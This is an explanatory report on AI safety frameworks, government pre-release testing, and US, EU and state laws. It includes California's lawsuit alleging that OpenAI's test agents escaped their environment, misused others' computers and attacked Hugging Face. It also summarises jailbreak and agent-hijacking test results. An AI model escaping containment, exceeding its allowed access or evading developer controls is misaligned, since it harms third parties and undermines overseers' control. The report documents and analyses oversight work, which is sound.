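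They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should be campaigning harder for regulation. They say it could also have made some easy promises on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

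Anthropic's argument depends on whether its place at the frontier makes AI safer, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that it does. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which one company pauses and less careful ones overtake it, had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge before finding out what would happen if it kept it. Williams and Freund were less alarmed than some critics because they had never thought a pause was likely.

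### What the current versions require

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to keep its protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, whatever its competitors do. Those protections include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and measures against the theft of model weights. The company must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The report covers all its public models and some used only in-house, including any deployed for large-scale autonomous research. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

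The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. An outside review is mandatory if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has withheld important information from the public version. The trust can also request a review at any time. Anthropic must also hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures.

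Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations involving models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. The first is when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second is when all its closest competitors can make such a case and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. If the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic had in mind when it rewrote the policy, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

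OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to meet its full requirements unless it decides that a competitor's behavior justifies an adjustment, whereas Anthropic takes on the stronger safeguards only when it has a lead or its competitors have them too. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit laws in California and the European Union, but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

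In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Two weeks later it rated Astra under the existing framework. The day before the announcement, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that in July the company had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

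## How did the US and British governments get to test models before release?

Under a safety framework, a developer runs its own tests and judges the results. A government that wants to check those results needs access to the model, and in 2023 neither Britain nor the United States had a law entitling it to that access. Britain began by asking developers for it. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give his government early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. He did not specify dates or models. That November he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

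### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the summit's better-known text, the Bletchley Declaration, on 1 November 2023. In the declaration, which no company signed, the governments agreed that developers of frontier models have a particularly strong responsibility for making them safe, including by testing them.

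The companies at a smaller meeting the next day, held without China, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. In a chair's statement published by the British government, the participants recognized that governments and developers both have a role in testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment. The governments also hoped to build their own testing capacity, share results and work towards common standards. The companies did not promise to hand over any particular model, to do so by a certain date, or to wait for the results before a launch.

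Sunak described this as a landmark agreement to work together on testing new models before their release. Later accounts often went further and said that the companies had pledged to give the UK institute, which opened during the summit, access to their models before release. A company that let the institute test a model a month after launch would have broken such a pledge, but it would still have been cooperating under the chair's statement.

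### Slow access in 2024

The *Financial Times* reported that by February 2024 developers were pressing the UK institute to explain which tests it would run, how long they would take and what feedback the companies would get. In April, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute access to models before release, although Google DeepMind had gone some way towards it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country.

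These objections were partly self-serving, but they described a real difficulty. A developer may have a near-final model for only a few weeks before launch, and an outside team needs some of that time to set up its tests. The Bletchley summit had not settled who would bear the delay. Clegg's complaint also suggested a possible solution, which was for governments to share the work. That April the British and American governments signed a memorandum under which their institutes would develop tests together. In June Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the UK institute before releasing it, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart.

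### The first American agreements

In August 2024, the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Unlike the chair's statement from Bletchley, the agreements covered specific companies and a specific stage. But as the Congressional Research Service points out, they did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and other frontier developers had not signed.

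The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet shortly before Anthropic released it in October 2024, and did the same with OpenAI's o1 before its full release in December. They evaluated the models' abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development. For cybersecurity, the US institute used 40 public challenges in which a model has to break into a deliberately flawed system or crack a code to find hidden text. The new Sonnet solved 32.5% of them, one challenge fewer than the best older model, which solved 35%. o1 solved 45%, including three cryptography problems that no earlier model had solved.

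The American testers also tried publicly available jailbreaks on Sonnet, and in most cases got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The institutes cautioned that they had limited time and resources. The companies could use the findings before launch, but the public had to wait for the reports, which the institutes published about four weeks after Sonnet's release and about two weeks after o1's.

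### New terms and three new signatories

Britain still depends on developers' consent for access to their models. The government signed legally non-binding memoranda on AI in general with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, and both companies agreed to continue working with the UK institute. In December 2025 the institute reached a broader research partnership with Google DeepMind that included access to the company's models.

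The US institute kept testing models under the Trump administration, which many people had expected to turn it from safety towards speeding up AI. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before they are publicly available and to study them afterwards (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST). The older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The institute had renegotiated their terms to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, but officials did not disclose the changes.

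Meta and Amazon were not among the five developers with agreements, although both had attended the Bletchley summit and had promised the White House in 2023 that they would red-team their models. Meta later attended a White House briefing on testing and signed a separate accord with the administration in September 2026. That accord covers internal controls and outside auditors but does not give the government access to models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported in December that the signatories had agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year.

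The timing of the May agreements suggests that the companies had other motives besides the value of testing. A day earlier, the press had reported that the administration was considering requiring clearance for new models before release. Agreements take longer than a day to negotiate, so the reports cannot have caused them, but large companies with offices in Washington probably knew that officials were discussing the idea. Agreeing to voluntary tests was an easy way for them to show that a requirement was unnecessary.

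By then the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that had not been released. That total appears to include tests done after deployment. The institute has also evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and it needed no agreement to do so because anyone can download them. Officials did not say which models they had tested, according to *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. OpenAI confirmed that it had supplied GPT-5.5 before its launch.

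### How a government test runs

The developer usually keeps the model on its own servers and gives the testers remote access, so the weights do not leave the company. It often provides a version with reduced or removed safeguards. If the ordinary version refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the testers learn that the refusal works but not whether the model could explain it without safeguards. Testing the version with fewer or no safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed them or stole the weights. The testers need the version that customers will use to judge the safeguards themselves.

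Some questions require knowledge that the institute's staff lack or may not discuss on an open network. The US institute can therefore test models in classified settings and include evaluators from other parts of government. In November 2024, it also set up the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which brings together specialists from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among other agencies. They regularly give feedback on the evaluations. Staff at a nuclear weapons laboratory, for example, can recognize a dangerous answer about weapon design that a computer scientist would mistake for textbook material.

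The testers then report to the developer, which decides what to fix. OpenAI described this process in unusual detail in September 2025. The US institute had received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws. An attacker could combine them with a technique for hijacking the agent to take over the systems the agent could reach. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. In this case, early access helped the testers mainly after the launch, because it had taught them how the product was built.

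In April 2026, the UK institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced and offered only to selected partners so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The institute ran the model on a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

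Neither institute can stop a release. NIST says the American agreements are meant for sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements and giving the government a clear understanding of what AI can do. A developer that disagrees with the testers can still launch on schedule. It might hesitate, though, because the government has other powers, and the government used one of them on Anthropic in June 2026.

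### What the executive order says

The abilities of Mythos also changed the politics of testing. In May 2026 the White House invited leading AI executives to the signing of an executive order on the review of advanced models, then postponed it at short notice (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). President Trump feared that the order would slow American companies down. One of his concerns was the length of the review (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*). The draft had allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version that Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. The LessWrong commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* called the cut probably a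 good change, since 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle.

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to produce, among other things, a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides whether a model is above the threshold after consulting other officials.

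The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

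Reports disagree about which release the 30 days of government access come before. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* puts them before public release, as do The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and several other outlets. In its account of the access provision, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), puts them before a "broader" release. Under the order itself, the government gets access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner.

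The difference affects how long the public may have to wait. If a developer hands over a covered model on 1 March and the government uses its full 30 days, the developer can give the model to partners such as a bank and a software company on 31 March, so that they can look for weaknesses in their systems. The order does not specify how long these partners should have the model before everyone else gets it, so the public launch could come on 1 April or in July. The order also does not address a developer that wants to skip the partners and release directly to the public. Presumably the 30 days would then run before the public launch, which may be why so many reports described them that way.

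The order covers models based on their hacking ability, so it would not cover one that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking. The US institute's work is broader and includes risks from biology and chemistry. The order also gave the institute a less central role. In May NIST had called it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. Under the June order, the NSA decides which models are covered, and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, is one of several offices that the lead departments have to consult. Commerce had an even smaller role in the draft, since BGR notes that the White House added the commerce secretary to the chain only in the signed version.

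In October Mingyan Liu criticized this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake. Liu proposed that federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and experience with these agencies, and they do not depend on money from developers. But outside assessment would add time to a review that lasts at most 30 days.

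### Is the review voluntary?

Under the order, nothing in its third section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. This clause limits what officials can claim the section allows, but does not affect their powers under other laws. The legal site Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have set up a permit system anyway without a basis in a statute, and the order does not cite one.

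On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newly launched Fable 5 and to Mythos 5. These controls, which restrict who may receive technology the government considers sensitive, in practice took both models off the market. RUSI, a British defense think tank, attributes the decision partly to a disagreement over a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit, in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The government later worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned.

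Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the wider release.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, concludes that the review is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The center is a left-leaning think tank that often opposes the administration, but the LessWrong commentary made the same prediction when Trump signed the order. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he objects that Congress never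 authorized such a system and that officials could secretly use it to favor friends or punish enemies.

The case is a strong account of the pressure on companies but a weaker account of the order, because the framework did not yet exist when Anthropic lost its models, so refusing a review under it could not have been the reason. Developers also have more ordinary reasons to take part. Levi and colleagues expect that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become trusted partners.

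### The framework completed in August

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August 2026 deadline but chose not to publish it. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had earlier commented on a draft (The Next Web, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

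Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the government must store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who uses them, and officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. These details fill in some of what the order had left open about confidentiality and insider risk. They also address an obvious worry for developers, since a government system that holds several companies' unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download, once developers have released them (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

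Otherwise the framework seems to have added procedure to testing that was already under way. Semafor expected it to mirror the existing evaluations (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*), and Google had said in July that it gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. But developers outside the August meeting cannot read the rules they would be volunteering to follow, and the threshold for a covered model is classified. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports critics' warning that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

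Secrecy about the threshold is defensible, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train for it. That does not explain why the administration also withholds the rules on access, confidentiality and the choice of partners, since the order classifies only the benchmarking process. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that officials also told the US institute to pause publication of its own model reviews while they put the order into effect.

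As a result, outsiders depend on the companies to learn whether a test took place. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and that the process had been "productive", but neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or even confirm that a developer took part (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A month earlier, the US government had reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers.

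## How far has testing spread into law and to other countries?

The American and British institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The European Union has passed a law that requires developers of the most powerful models to test them. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so how much testing they must do depends largely on what each company puts in its framework.

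| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation that brings a model within the law | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Evaluate the model and reduce its risks | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
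| Start date | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Europe's duty to test

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can add models below that level, and a developer can argue that its own model does not pose systemic risk.

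Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", the Act's term for red-teaming. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article does not specify whether the tests must come before release. The Act's preamble calls for evaluations in particular before a model first goes on the market, but in EU law a preamble guides the reading of the articles and does not create duties of its own.

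The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The American and British institutes have no such powers. But the Act does not require developers to submit every model to the AI Office for testing before launch.

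The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter agrees to write a safety framework and to assess each model for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Article 55 doesn't say when testing must happen, but the code requires the company to finish a full assessment before putting the model on the market and to send the AI Office a report. The company must also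 generally bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when it can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed.

The code also limits developers' freedom to choose which dangers to assess. By signing it, OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation, which its Preparedness Framework does not track.

### Who signed the code

About two dozen companies signed the code at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed despite saying that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

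Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He objected to the code in general, so it is unclear from this whether Meta objected to the testing provisions in particular. Meta was still bound by Article 55 of the Act.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and objected to the copyright provisions as overreach. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, which asked for much less testing than this chapter does. The difference may be that in Europe the company already had a legal duty to test, and the code gave it a clear way to meet that duty.

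### California's duty to follow a published framework

California's legislature approved SB 1047 in 2024, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and set up a group of experts to study the subject. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which adopts key parts of the group's report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

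The law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

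The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model is dangerous, its use of outside assessors, and its review of assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. A company could hardly describe these without planning some tests, but the law does not list any tests the company must run or scores that should stop a release.

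The law makes a firm promise riskier for a developer than a vague one. Suppose one developer writes that it will run a full set of hacking tests on every new model, and another writes that it will assess cyber risk "as appropriate". If both release a model after only a quick check, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded were already vague about what a company would do if its safeguards were not ready.

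A company can also change its framework without anyone's permission, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore legally drop a promised test before its next model, provided it publicly explained why.

The duty to report results is firmer. A large developer that deploys a new or substantially modified model must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report is due before or at deployment, and a system card can serve as the report. The company may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must describe the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

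SB 53 also defines "deploy", which helps settle what counts as a release, at least in California. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under this definition, Anthropic would have been deploying Claude Mythos Preview when it offered the model to selected partners so that they could find flaws in their software. Giving a model to the UK institute for testing is not deployment, and neither is letting staff use it as a coding agent.

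Under a separate rule for internal use, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. The office keeps these summaries confidential. Lawmakers removed an earlier requirement to publish the internal assessments, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The same changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to an earlier analysis for the Assembly, another version would have required annual outside audits of whether companies followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits.

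Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalty. The penalty applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or that makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. Employees who work on safety risks can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law.

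The legislature found that major developers had already voluntarily established safety frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. Finnemore describes a similar path from best practice to statute for other professional norms in computing. The law leaves most of the frameworks' content to the companies, so the findings do not show that lawmakers thought each company's framework was good.

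### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the final version uses the same language on frameworks as California's law and borrows its rules on transparency reports. A company that already complies in California will therefore have little to add to its testing for New York.

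The amendment also brought the penalties closer to California's. A first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million, where the original law allowed $10 million, and the limit for later violations is $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. California allows 15 days from discovery. Both states require notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

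A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write regulations, including further reporting requirements. That power could eventually matter more than the shorter deadline, because the office could require more information about tests without a new vote in the legislature. Wiley Rein sees the law as in tension with the Trump administration's wish for one federal standard. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it.

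Newsom has nonetheless continued to add state rules. By the beginning of October 2026, he had signed two more bills meant to strengthen safeguards on AI systems and an order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The suit concerns how OpenAI ran the test that led to the attack, rather than a failure to test. Bonta alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape, without proper oversight.

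The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

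The complaint's caption cites two older California laws but not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public with its assurances about monitoring and secure test environments. Lawyers had warned in 2023 that the White House commitments exposed companies to a similar claim.

The other law concerns public nuisance, which means harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the tests' social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

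Some of the allegations would fit SB 53 well. The complaint accuses OpenAI of violating its own internal policies, and SB 53 penalizes a large developer that does not follow its published framework. A breach of SB 53 might also support the Unfair Competition Law claim, since that law covers unlawful practices in general. But the only remedy SB 53 provides for that breach is a fine. Under the older laws, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models and to give up any profits from the conduct.

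The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The state would need to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach $1 million, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations.

SB 53's incident rules might not have helped much either. A break-in at another company counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, the damage amounts to a catastrophe, or a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it is exempt. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deception, so the exemption may not apply to the July attack, but the state would still have to show the increase in risk.

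Bonta opened an investigation in September and issued a subpoena at the end of that month. He now alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that these are incidents OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyber attacks. Bonta's statement, which calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", could give the impression that all of them were attacks.

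OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Even if that is true, the company's assurances could still have been misleading, as the state alleges. No court had ruled on the claims when the state sued.

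The state objects in particular that OpenAI leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models. Government testers often work with models without safeguards too. If the state wins, the most useful order would probably concern how developers contain such tests and monitor the agents. Requiring testers to keep the ordinary safeguards on would make the tests less informative.

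### Institutes in other countries

Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024, and Singapore gave the role to an existing research center a few months later. Canada and South Korea opened theirs that November, and India announced one in January 2025, to be run through a group of universities and research bodies. The EU's AI Office does similar work and is the only one of these bodies that has powers under the AI Act.

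South Korea also has a law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computation to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing them.

Britain and the United States have done most of the publicly documented government testing of named models before release, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 as early examples. Japan's institute has published guides to evaluation and red-teaming. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic to cooperate on evaluation methods, but such an agreement does not give an institute early access to a particular model. Canada's institute has mostly funded and carried out research.

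The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In their joint exercises, they have mainly tried to work out how testers in different countries can get comparable results.

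In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released for anyone to download. They measured its general academic knowledge, its ability to answer from a given text without inventing things, and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in how they set up the same test could change the score. This matters for Clegg's complaint about having to satisfy a different tester in every country, since one institute can rely on another's result only if both would have measured the same thing.

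Singapore and Japan led the second exercise, which examined the safeguards of two downloadable models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, a weakness that a developer testing only in English would miss. The testers also found that they still needed people to check the grades AI models gave the answers. Few companies could easily assemble speakers of all ten languages, so governments can contribute to this testing even without early access to models.

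The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. In the cybersecurity tests, settings such as the number of attempts and the amount of text an agent could produce affected how capable it appeared. A government that wanted to use a score as a legal threshold would first have to specify those settings.

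### Chinese developers

China has required a form of testing before release since August 2023, earlier than the EU. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A technical standard from 2024 called for companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for their services to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample.

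Most of the risks this standard covers concern content, such as political speech that the state forbids, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass and still be able to help someone attack a computer network. The rules also do not apply to models that a company does not offer to the public in China. China therefore requires testing before launch, backed by a regulator, but the requirement covers little of what Western developers mean by dangerous-capability evaluation.

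Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. None of the three had published a safety framework when Stelling and colleagues surveyed the signatories.

In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments organized by China's AI Industry Alliance, which has close ties to the government. They promised to red-team their models, protect them against theft and be more open about the models' abilities and limits. These promises overlap considerably with those American companies made to the White House, which could come from copying or from engineers in both countries choosing the obvious precautions. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Chinese commitments did not require signatories to publish thresholds at which they would stop.

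Chinese companies have generally published less about dangerous capabilities than Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model included safety tests when *Nature* published it in September 2025, about eight months after the model's release. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has gone further. It published a framework for managing frontier risks with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025, then tested Chinese and American models for dangers such as hacking, help with biological weapons and self-copying. It concluded that none had crossed its "red lines", though several had reached levels that called for stronger safeguards. The models were already public, so this was not pre-deployment testing either.

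The US institute also tests Chinese models after their release. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with several American ones. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

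The institute belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American industry, and the commerce secretary presented the results as evidence of American leadership, so the choice of comparisons deserves some caution. But anyone can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the tests, which outsiders cannot do with an unreleased model that a developer lends to a government for a few weeks. The disadvantage of testing after release is that DeepSeek could not use the findings to fix the versions people had already downloaded.

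## What counts as adequate testing?

None of the laws in Europe, California and New York names a test that every model must take, a minimum time for testers or a score at which a model is too dangerous to release. Developers, governments and outside testers disagree on all these points, so two companies can both truthfully say they tested a model before release even if one did far more testing than the other.

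### When the duty to test begins

A company whose engineers write production code with an unreleased model has not deployed it under California's SB 53, but it has under the wider definition in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which includes "applying it to certain real-world tasks". The White House commitments, whose scope officials changed within two months, promised a full red-teaming regime only for major public releases.

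OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models the company has released and, "in some cases", those it uses internally, where the concern is that a model could get around human oversight. Its *Preparedness Framework* goes further, covering any internal use of a model like Astra. OpenAI says its internal practices under the *Preparedness Framework* "go beyond current legal requirements", so it could presumably drop some of them and still obey the law.

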